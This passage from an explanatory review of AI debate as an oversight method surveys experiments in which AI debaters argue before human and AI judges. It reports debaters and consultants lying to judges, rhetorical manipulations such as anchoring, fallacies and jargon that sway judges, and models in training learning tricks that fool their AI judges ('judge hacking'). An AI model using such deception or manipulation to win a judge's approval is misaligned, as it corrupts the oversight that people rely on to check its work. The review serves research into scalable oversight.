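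The two arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other, and rebuttal is central to debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added counterarguments and gave judges five minutes. Judges picked the right answer 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counterarguments, slightly less than the 74.8% with only the story and quotations, though the difference could be chance.

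Michael and colleagues got a better result after switching to judges who couldn't read the story at all and debaters who mostly came from New York University's debate team. Debaters could quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The researchers estimated that someone with the whole story would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

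The judges' mistakes suggest that debate helped because the honest side could quote the key evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get that evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in a quarter of them the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie.

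GPT-4 was a poor substitute for the students. When it played both debater and consultant, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. As a consultant, it was so unconvincing when it lied that judges did better when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Consultancy can therefore also be too strong a baseline for debate, if the consultant is bad at deceiving judges.

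In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made AI debaters more convincing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The judges again couldn't see the story.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

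Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. The AI judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive but less accurate when consultants were, because the extra persuasiveness helped consultants most when they were wrong. This is encouraging if developers are going to reward debaters for winning.

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk that reviews these experiments, mentions that the AI judge that scored 54% after consultancy believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that believes the consultant equally often whether the answer is right or wrong must score 50% when half the answers are wrong. Much of the 22-point gap between debate and consultancy therefore reflects how readily this one judge believed the consultant.

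### How much of the gain was hidden evidence?

A judge who can't read the story benefits from anything that reveals parts of it. Khan and colleagues tested how much the arguments contributed. Their AI judge was most accurate when the debaters gave only quotations, less accurate when they gave both quotations and arguments, and least accurate when they gave only arguments. The first experiment by Parrish and colleagues had suggested the same. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge couldn't tell.

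The amount of evidence doesn't fully explain the difference, though. In the 2023 experiment, human consultants showed judges more of the story than debaters did, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5%, but judges still did worse with consultants. Debate seems to have helped because each debater had a reason to quote passages the other left out. That is valuable to a judge who lacks the documents, but it is much weaker evidence that debate would help a novice who has all the documents and can't follow them.

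Kenton and colleagues tested that situation with AI judges on nine tasks, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. Some tasks hid an article from the judge, as before. Debate helped all but the weakest judge on these, but every judge did better still if it could just read the article. The other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, hid nothing. Debate still beat consultancy with assigned answers there, but the more demanding comparison is with a judge who answers alone:

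- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after a debate.
- GPT-3.5 did slightly better.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse on the text tasks.

Two of these judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, come closest to the case that matters because they were weaker than the debaters but could follow them. They gained little or nothing from the debates. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is partly because developers train models to answer questions directly and seldom train them to judge debates, but they didn't test that explanation.

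In another test, the stronger model picked its own answer, which was right on 71% to 88% of the questions, depending on the type of task. When the model argued alone as a consultant, judges were about equally convinced whether its answer was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, judges rejected more of its right answers but caught many more of its wrong ones. On the reading tasks, judges were more accurate overall with the lone consultant, as expected when the consultant is usually right.

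Because none of these judges were people, a group at New York University tested five people who had no programming experience. The judges saw a short program and an input, followed a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4 Turbo, and then chose which of two outputs the program would produce. A second pilot used harder programs and Claude 3 Opus. The judges could also use a search engine, but visited less than one website on average.

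The researchers abandoned the project because they couldn't get a model to lie convincingly. On easy programs, the models argued so poorly for the wrong output that judges could usually tell when a lone consultant was wrong, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. On harder programs, the models made too many mistakes on both sides. Claude also refused to help when its instructions hinted at lying, so the researchers had to remove that wording. They didn't treat the outcome as evidence against debate, and each pilot had only ten debates and ten consultancies, too few to provide strong evidence either way. This kind of test is hard to run because it needs a model that understands the subject much better than the judge does and will also lie about it competently.

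### People judging unfamiliar science

Later experiments had people judge factual disputes outside fiction. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Some judges accepted the scientific consensus and others were skeptical of it. Across 448 debates and 448 consultancies, both groups were more accurate after debates, though people with mainstream views benefited more. When these mainstream judges started out wrong and stayed wrong, their confidence rose about twice as much after a consultancy as after a debate.

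Most people already had opinions about COVID-19, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that the public knows little about, including supersonic aircraft. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or had merely supported exploratory research. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to choose exploratory research, which is the wrong answer. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief of this kind.

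Each person picked an answer, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then answered again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. One group answered a different question on the same topic after the debate, to test whether any correction carried over. In the supersonic example, that question was whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 had been on a commercial flight or a test flight. Another group had a single consultant instead of two debaters.

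| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, then the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant. It is encouraging because the judges were ordinary people assessing unfamiliar subjects, and the debaters were far more capable than those of 2024. But the 16-point gain is less impressive than it sounds, because that group happened to start well below 50%. Guessing at random would have raised their accuracy by almost 9 points.

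The groups' different starting points also complicate the comparison between debate and consultancy. After the interaction, the two groups were about 9 points apart. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which would give that gap a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people improved after a debate than that debate works better than consultancy.

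The result is weaker still for related questions, where people scored 58.4%, not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because people ended up about equally accurate whether they answered the original question or a related one. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, which is too wide to show that accuracy was the same.

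People who were more confident after a debate were more likely to be right. The researchers pooled the single judges with others who had read a debate before a group discussion, and 61.3% of this pool were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74.0% were right. Developers could use only such confident verdicts in training, but they would have to pay for many judgments they didn't use. Raising the threshold to 85 left only 27.6% of the verdicts, and these were hardly more accurate (75.0%).

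### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges in two conditions. In one, the judge simply answered before and after the debate. In the other, they instructed the judge to hold a general belief about the topic, which was true in half the cases and false in the other half. Asterisks mark significant changes.

| Judge | No instructed belief | Instructed belief |
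|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90%* | 52% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60%* |

The paper's title is too strong in saying that weaker AI models don't correct their judgments. When the models weren't instructed to hold a belief, they were at least 85% accurate before the debate, so they had much less to correct than the people, who started at 41%. Even Claude Sonnet 4, which got worse, was right far more often after a debate than the people were. These results give little evidence about how debate affects a judge who doesn't already know most of the answers.

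Instructing the models to believe something false lowers their scores to about 50%, but a model that keeps a false belief after a debate may be following its instructions, which a person reading the same debate wouldn't have. When the instructed belief was false, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8%.

The small models' results are more worrying for automated oversight, because these models are much weaker than Claude Opus 4.5. Carro and colleagues tested three with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and all three became less accurate after reading debates. Only the drop for Google's Gemma 3 4B, from 72% to 48%, was significant.

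### A critic that can agree

By this point, the results seemed to depend on which models judged which debates. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried to work out what makes the difference. Their judges could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, and no model had to defend an assigned answer. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. Another copy, the critic, read it and said whether it agreed. Both then argued for their positions, and a weaker model labeled the solution correct or incorrect. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution without a critic, as in open consultancy.

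The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from colored grids and applies it to a new grid. A program could check every answer, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong.

They didn't score judges by plain accuracy, which can flatter a judge who accepts everything. If 74 out of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is right 74% of the time without looking at any of them. Instead, they calculated a score called F1 for each of the two verdicts:

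F1 = 2 × justified verdicts of that kind ÷ (2 × justified verdicts of that kind + all mistaken verdicts)

and averaged the two scores, which gives *macro-F1*. The judge who accepts everything gets 148 ÷ (148 + 26), or 0.85, for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", an average of only 0.43.

The table shows how often each model could solve the problems itself and how many percentage points of macro-F1 the judge gained when a critic took part.

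| Task | Debater (solves) | Judge (solves) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |

The three large gains are statistically significant, and the two small differences could be due to chance. The size of the gains depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, because the judge did better after hearing the proposer alone. Elasky and colleagues regard 7.3 as the safer figure for that pair.

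Where debate helped, it did so mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because accepting a wrong solution rewards a model for flawed work, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. A lone proposer, by contrast, made judges more likely to agree with it in general.

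### When does the critic's help get through?

Being better at checking solutions than at writing them, the asymmetry that Wei describes, isn't enough to make a debater helpful to a judge. All the debaters had this advantage, solving 60% to 74% of the problems but judging 76% to 91% of solutions correctly, yet two of the judges became no more accurate.

Elasky and colleagues also found that in the successful pairs, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the two unsuccessful pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening. In transcripts where the judge reached the right verdict, the successful judges more often checked the critic's claims themselves, while the unsuccessful ones tended to summarize them.

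| Judge | Proposer alone | Full debate | Critic's first message only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The last two judges checked the code less when a critic was present, apparently because they thought they could report what the critic said instead of looking for themselves.

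*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case where the critic's message worked. The problem was to build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it. The total is smallest when one point sits on top and all the others hang directly from it. With three points, the top one counts 3 and the others count 1 each, for a total of 5. With n points, the minimum is 2n − 1. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was smaller than n, so it would accept the impossible request n = 3 and s = 3.

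Without a critic, the judge checked a good deal, but only on the sample cases that came with the problem. The program handled those correctly, so the judge accepted it. The critic pointed to the star and gave an input on which the program would fail. The judge then worked out the minimum for itself, traced the three-point case, and rejected the program.

In another case, the critic was equally helpful, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, ignored it. The program's formula was right for n of 1 or more but wrong for n = 0, as the critic said. The judge produced a neat table of checks in which the program handled n = 0 as a special case, though the program contained no such case. To a developer skimming the verdict, this would have looked like careful verification.

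These explanations fit the five pairs well, but five is a small number. Both unsuccessful pairs lacked a better critic and had a judge that stopped checking, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The successful pairs were also the most capable. The paper says the judge's raw ability doesn't predict where debate helps, but a summary the researchers later added to their plainer account says debate helped once the judge was above a certain level of ability. With so few pairs, either reading is possible. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of the puzzles and still made good use of its critic, though it may be capable in other respects.

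The researchers suggest that before developers use debate to label answers, they test it on a small set of examples with known answers. They would measure whether the critic outperforms the judge and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The examples must resemble the real task, and these are easy to get for code but difficult to get for research plans.

A novice can check some of a critic's claims but not others. If a critic says that the tram report counts the same commuters twice in its passenger forecast, the official can check the two tables. But if the claim is that the tunnel design misreads a soil test, the official must trust either the critic or the proposer, which is Goldman's problem of two experts who disagree. Even a sound objection may not show that the answer is wrong. In trial debates on mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues found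 that models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic could expose a bad step in a solution whose answer was correct.

### Does the judge need the rest of the debate?

Elasky and colleagues also ran debates that stopped after the critic's first message. For the three successful pairs, the judges did about as well as with full debates and gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Earlier experiments had provided some evidence that later rounds add little. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and the AI judges that Khan and colleagues tested did best after one or two.

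This result doesn't fit the theory of debate well. The debate about the 1,024 numbers needed many rounds to reach something the judge could check, but in the programming problems the critic could provide that immediately by naming an input on which the program fails. The result therefore supports using critics like CriticGPT more than it supports debate, and a single critique takes less work to produce than several rounds of argument.

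Later rounds might still matter in conditions the experiment didn't test. The critics rarely made up objections and mostly erred by approving wrong solutions. The proposer's reply would be more useful to a judge if the critic invented flaws. A dispute about a hundred-page report may also take several steps to narrow down. None of the models had been trained for debate, so they may have used a second or third turn poorly.

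### Letting the experts settle it

If weak judges can't make good use of an argument between experts, the experts could try to resolve it first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method based on human mediation. Two models that disagree about a question look for the *crux*, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

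The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two stronger models had initially been right. Averaged over two pairs of experts and two weak judges, the results were:

| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two separate reports, one from each model | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

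The debate figure is poor because one of the two experts was always right, so a judge who tossed a coin between them would have scored 50%. These judges did better when they read two reports that didn't respond to each other.

The advantage of disagreement resolution over debate depended on the judge. It beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest of three levels of judge, but trailed debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger levels. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can learn something from watching the experts attack each other's arguments, and lose this when the experts settle the matter themselves. The advantage also depended on which models served as the experts. It averaged 21.3 points with one pair but only 4.3 with the other, and with the second pair the two separate reports worked better than either debate or disagreement resolution.

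A judge who always sided with the stronger of the two experts would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than after disagreement resolution. The judge would need to know which expert was stronger, but a developer can often learn this from the models' past results. So the method has much the same problem as the research questions and chat sessions discussed earlier, because it does no better than simple deference.

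The judge may be deferring to the experts. The two experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini, one of the weak judges, accepted their agreed answer 605 times out of 607, even though they had agreed on the wrong answer more than a third of the time. Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts are honestly looking for the truth, and they warn that two models can settle on the same mistake.

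## What can still mislead the judge of a debate?

When two models make the same mistake, the judge never hears an objection to it. But a judge who hears a good objection can still reject it, perhaps because of carelessness or a false belief. Carelessness causes *random* errors, which the same judge might not make on another day and other judges might not make at all. A false belief causes *systematic* errors, which a judge repeats whenever the question comes up and which other judges may share.

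A majority vote reduces random errors but can make systematic ones worse. If judges decide independently, the majority is right this often:

| Number of judges | Each is right 70% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 7 | 87% | 29% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

If a debater finds a question or a way of arguing that pushes each judge's accuracy below 50%, 25 judges will do worse than one.

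### Aiming at a mistake

A "100-year flood" is a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year, so the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is about 26%, however recent the last one was. The official with the tram report might instead believe that such a flood comes once every hundred years. A debater who wants to play down the risk to a tram depot could then end the debate on the point that the site had its 100-year flood in 2015. Judging 99 out of 100 such small questions correctly won't help the official much if the debate always ends on the one they get wrong.

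Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, discusses this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). Asking several times removes random noise from people's answers. To get around a systematic error, the method has to ask something else, such as how likely a flood is in any single year. But nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. Irving therefore assumes only that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and proposes an extra rule:

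1. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it.
2. Bob picks a set of questions that makes up at most ε of all the questions a judge might face.
3. Whenever the debate puts one of these questions to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument would still hold despite that share of errors. She loses if her argument depends entirely on one answer about floods, but she can win if many separate answers support it.

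Deciding which questions to count is difficult. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters lead them mostly to questions from that 1%. Developers can at least see which questions the debaters choose by running them. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, also objected that nobody can measure ε on questions without known answers, and that Bob might need to corrupt only the few answers that bear on the claim. If questions about flooding make up 0.5% of all questions and ε is 1%, Bob can change the answers to all of them, and Alice can't prove anything about floods. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes estimate ε better. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it a little. He conceded that this second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by what the system can tolerate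 instead of by what is safe.

Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can test, which requires knowing what people get wrong. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call the cognitive and social side of these judgments "strikingly under-examined". They name five limits on human supervision: biased judgment that shifts with context, contested values, scarce attention, trouble reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check the work. Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgment to be systematically flawed on fuzzy tasks, so people checking such work would tend to miss the same errors.

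### Detective stories with a known culprit

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at Brown University measured how far rhetoric can move the judge of a debate. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, they generated debates about four short detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent character whom the story's readers had suspected most. Each gave an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The researchers told both debaters to stick to the facts of the story. The judges had not read the stories.

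The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways. In the *anchoring* version, the debater kept building on the facts from its opening. The other versions added logical fallacies (such as a false choice between two options), professional-sounding jargon, or extra length. The researchers made two versions of each manipulation for each side of each story. Including the four originals, this made 68 debates. The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

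People chose the first speaker's suspect 67% of the time when the rewriting favored the first speaker and 50% when it favored the second. The average shift toward the favored side is half that difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

| Manipulation | Shift toward the side that used it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
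| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of the four is statistically significant on its own, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Extra length came closest to significance, but the longer versions also included one more supporting reason, which a judge could reasonably take into account.

The manipulations helped whichever side used them, so they could push a judge toward the truth as well as away from it. If both debaters used them equally well, the effects might cancel out, but the experiment included no such debates. The 8.6-point figure doesn't measure the effect of ordinary jargon or padding, because the researchers showed every rewritten debate to six AI judges and kept it only if it moved at least one of them toward the manipulated side and none away from it. This selection is fairly realistic, since a debater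 that learns by trial and error would also keep whatever works.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the rebuttal addressed the original argument instead of the manipulated one. In a real debate, the opponent could point out the fallacy. The experiment shows that people can be swayed by these tactics, but it probably overstates how well the tactics work against a debater who can reply.

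Four stories are also too few to separate the effect of speaking order from that of story difficulty. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, and that debater went first in the two stories that judges found easiest, so the difference may have nothing to do with the order.

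### Who resisted?

Being familiar with a manipulation did not help people resist it. Experience with debates didn't make them more accurate either, and people who knew detective stories well did worse than those who didn't (42% against 58%).

After people gave their verdicts, the researchers asked them whether either side had seemed biased. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% said yes, but so did 49% of those who had read an original. The 30% who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen that side's suspect less often than the others had (48% against 63%), but they were no more accurate in identifying the culprit. Some of them may have called a side biased because they had already rejected its argument.

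The most promising sign comes from only nine of the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analyzed. These nine based their verdict on a contradiction in the story or in someone's testimony, and all of them were right. Eight of them had read a manipulated debate, and two of those eight sided with the manipulator, compared with 119 of the other 188 people who had read one. But all nine had judged the easiest story, in which a mother says that her missing son left his lunch on the kitchen counter, although the lunch is in his school locker. A novice can spot that contradiction just by comparing two statements.

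People who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. Much of this advantage came from a story about a stolen necklace, in which the thief's high heels had left marks in the carpet. There, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the story about the lunch, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. People who relied on physical evidence weren't protected from the manipulations either, since 69% of them sided with the manipulator when there was one.

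AI judges can be persuaded too. Legal Futures, a legal news site, reports a test in which an AI prosecutor and an AI defender argued before an AI judge, using evidence from real court cases. Across 20 systems, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the more extreme contests. The right verdict doesn't depend on which side has the better model, though some of these wins may be deserved because a stronger advocate may also find better arguments.

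### Panels of people

A debater can win by exploiting the judge's errors, which Voudouris, Witte and Akata call "judge hacking" in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). They argue that a panel should be harder to mislead than one person if its members make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues report that the three researchers think diverse juries might reduce the danger but expect larger panels to do little good if the members share a bias.

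Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel with the debates about supersonic aircraft and other unfamiliar technology. A majority vote counts every verdict equally, while a weighted vote counts each in proportion to the judge's confidence, so one judge who is 90% confident outvotes two who are 30% and 40% confident. Other panels discussed the debate after reading it.

| How people decided | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
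|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the gains for the two kinds of vote are statistically significant, and they combine the effects of the debate and the panel. The researchers formed these votes from verdicts they had already collected, and the individual judges in that pool were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. So the majority vote added about one percentage point to a single judge's accuracy, and the weighted vote added about four. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, which would give each final figure a margin of error of about 11 points. It is therefore much clearer that debate helped these people than that voting did.

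Weighted voting also depends on confident judges being right more often. That held in this experiment, but in the detective stories the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the manipulator. If a debater can make judges confident in the wrong answer, weighting makes their votes count more.

### Why right minorities gave way

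Voting did not significantly improve the AI panels' accuracy. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% with a majority vote and from 52.5% to 55.3% with a weighted one. Panels of seven were not significantly better. The experiment's design made large gains unlikely. The researchers again instructed judges to hold true or false beliefs, and in half the panels they assigned the false belief to one more judge than the true belief. Most judges kept to their instructions, so the vote usually matched the belief assigned to the majority.

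In the three-judge panels, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Carro and colleagues call this conformity, because judges moved toward the more common answer whether or not it was right.

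Conformity alone would make right and wrong minorities give way equally often. They didn't:

| Panel | Right minority switches to the wrong answer | Wrong minority switches to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 judges, same model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 judges, same model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 judges, different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 judges, different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Low confidence doesn't explain why right minorities gave way more often than wrong ones in the uniform panels. In panels of three, right minorities were slightly more confident than wrong ones and faced less confident majorities. Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers, which they had written to sound plausible, may have been more persuasive. Alternatively, the judges may have committed more firmly to the false beliefs, although the researchers instilled true and false beliefs in the same way. This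 could conceivably have happened if some judges were only following their instructions. In the panels of three, the difference in how often minorities gave way could also be due to chance.

The diverse panels drew on five models and gave the judges different demographic backgrounds. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of uniform panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. But the diverse panels were at 61.3% before the debate, so the debate and discussion together raised their accuracy by only three points. The researchers changed the models and the backgrounds at the same time, so either could have caused the difference between diverse and uniform panels. They also didn't test voting in diverse panels.

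### Different models, same mistakes

Using different models doesn't guarantee different errors. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, had 16 small models judge whether solutions to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning were correct. They formed all ten three-model juries from the best five. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than its best member. If three judges of that quality made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 97% of the time.

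Their explanation uses the correlation ρ between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. When a panel averages K equally accurate judges, the share of one judge's random variation that remains is

(1 + (K − 1) × ρ) ÷ K

Averaging three judges' scores leaves 33% of a single judge's error variance if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, but 93% if ρ is 0.9. With ρ at 0.9, even a thousand judges would leave 90%. Choosing judges with different weaknesses would help more than adding judges, but developers would need to know which questions each judge gets wrong.

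These models were given the reference answer, so their task was much easier than judging a debate. Some of the shared mistakes may also be errors in the automatic marking, which can mark a correct answer wrong because it is written in an unusual way. Every judge who accepted that answer would then seem to have made the same mistake.

Discussion did not help these judges either. The best group of different models scored 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member, while the best group of identical models lost only 0.8 points. Laddha and colleagues suspect that a simple right-or-wrong verdict gives models little to discuss, so a judge who had the right answer can adopt another's confident mistake. The result makes the gain in Carro's diverse panels look less dependable, though the two experiments used very different models and tasks.

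### Remedies with and without evidence

Some experimental evidence supports using diverse panels, mainly one test in which researchers assigned beliefs to AI judges and then had them discuss debates. The evidence that looking for contradictions helps is weaker still, because Liu and colleagues noticed that a few successful judges had done it but never asked anyone to do it.

Other remedies are only proposals. Irving's rule for letting Bob overwrite answers is theoretical, and it isn't clear how trained debaters would carry it out. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists how to weight people's responses as an open research problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges could work through a checklist before deciding, covering the evidence for each claim, the logic of the argument and the replies to objections. They cite research on courts in which such aids made judges' decisions more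 alike. That helps if the judges' errors were random, but a checklist with no question about what "100-year flood" means would leave every judge who misunderstands the term with the same wrong answer.

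## What happens when models are trained to convince a weaker judge?

The rewritten detective debates at Brown University misled people even though nobody had trained the debaters on those people's verdicts. Training on a judge's verdicts gives a model thousands of chances to learn what the judge accepts. A test on a fixed model shows only how the judge handles the model's current answers, which training will change.

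An invented example shows how far off such a test can be. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 5% of ordinary wrong ones, but 4 in every 1,000 answers are wrong in a way this judge always accepts. In a test, the judge would accept only 6% of wrong answers, which looks excellent. Idealized training then multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × score), as in RLHF, where the score is the chance that the judge accepts it.

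| Strength of training (β) | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 60% |
| 5 | 89% | 98% |
| 20 | 90% | 95% |
| 50 | 95% | 50% |
| 80 | over 99% | 5% |

The judge is the same in every row. Light training helps a lot because it removes the ordinary wrong answers, but heavier training favors the rare answers that the judge always accepts. A developer who could see only the middle column would choose the last row.

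### AI judges in place of raters

In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the reward, so developers don't need people to rate the answers. RLAIF suits tasks that have no answer key and produce too much text for people to read. Developers may well use one generation of models to judge the next, and the judge would then usually be the weaker model.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared a judge's test results with its effect in training. They trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Some gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. On a fixed set of answers, the two kinds agreed with the stronger judge to a similar degree.

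Models trained with the judges that scored immediately earned increasing rewards from those judges, while the stronger judge's ratings of them kept falling. Models trained with the reasoning judges also got high ratings from the stronger judge, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that these models had learned a trick that fooled it. The trick also worked on the judge of a public benchmark, where a small model with 8 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at creative writing about 90% of the time.

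Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on grade-school mathematics against several judges that never changed. These are results for the smaller model, with half a billion parameters, on 200 problems it had not trained on:

| Judge | Answers accepted, before → after | Answers right, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
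| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The wrong answers that the judge accepted could contain simple errors. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a fluent solution by the larger model in which every step was right except the last sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

In one planned comparison, Wang paired a 3-billion-parameter judge with the smaller model and a 7-billion-parameter judge with the larger one. The 3-billion judge had the bigger lead over its model, yet its model fooled it about 3.5 times sooner. How long a judge holds out may therefore depend more on its ability than on its lead over the model. But Wang had only 12 pairings of model and judge, too few to separate the effects of ability and lead, and in nearly all of them the judge was at least as large as the model.

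### Two earlier attempts

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a small Llama model to debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on people's verdicts. Each debater argued for an assigned answer and received a reward based on the judge's confidence in it. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during training. A consultant trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

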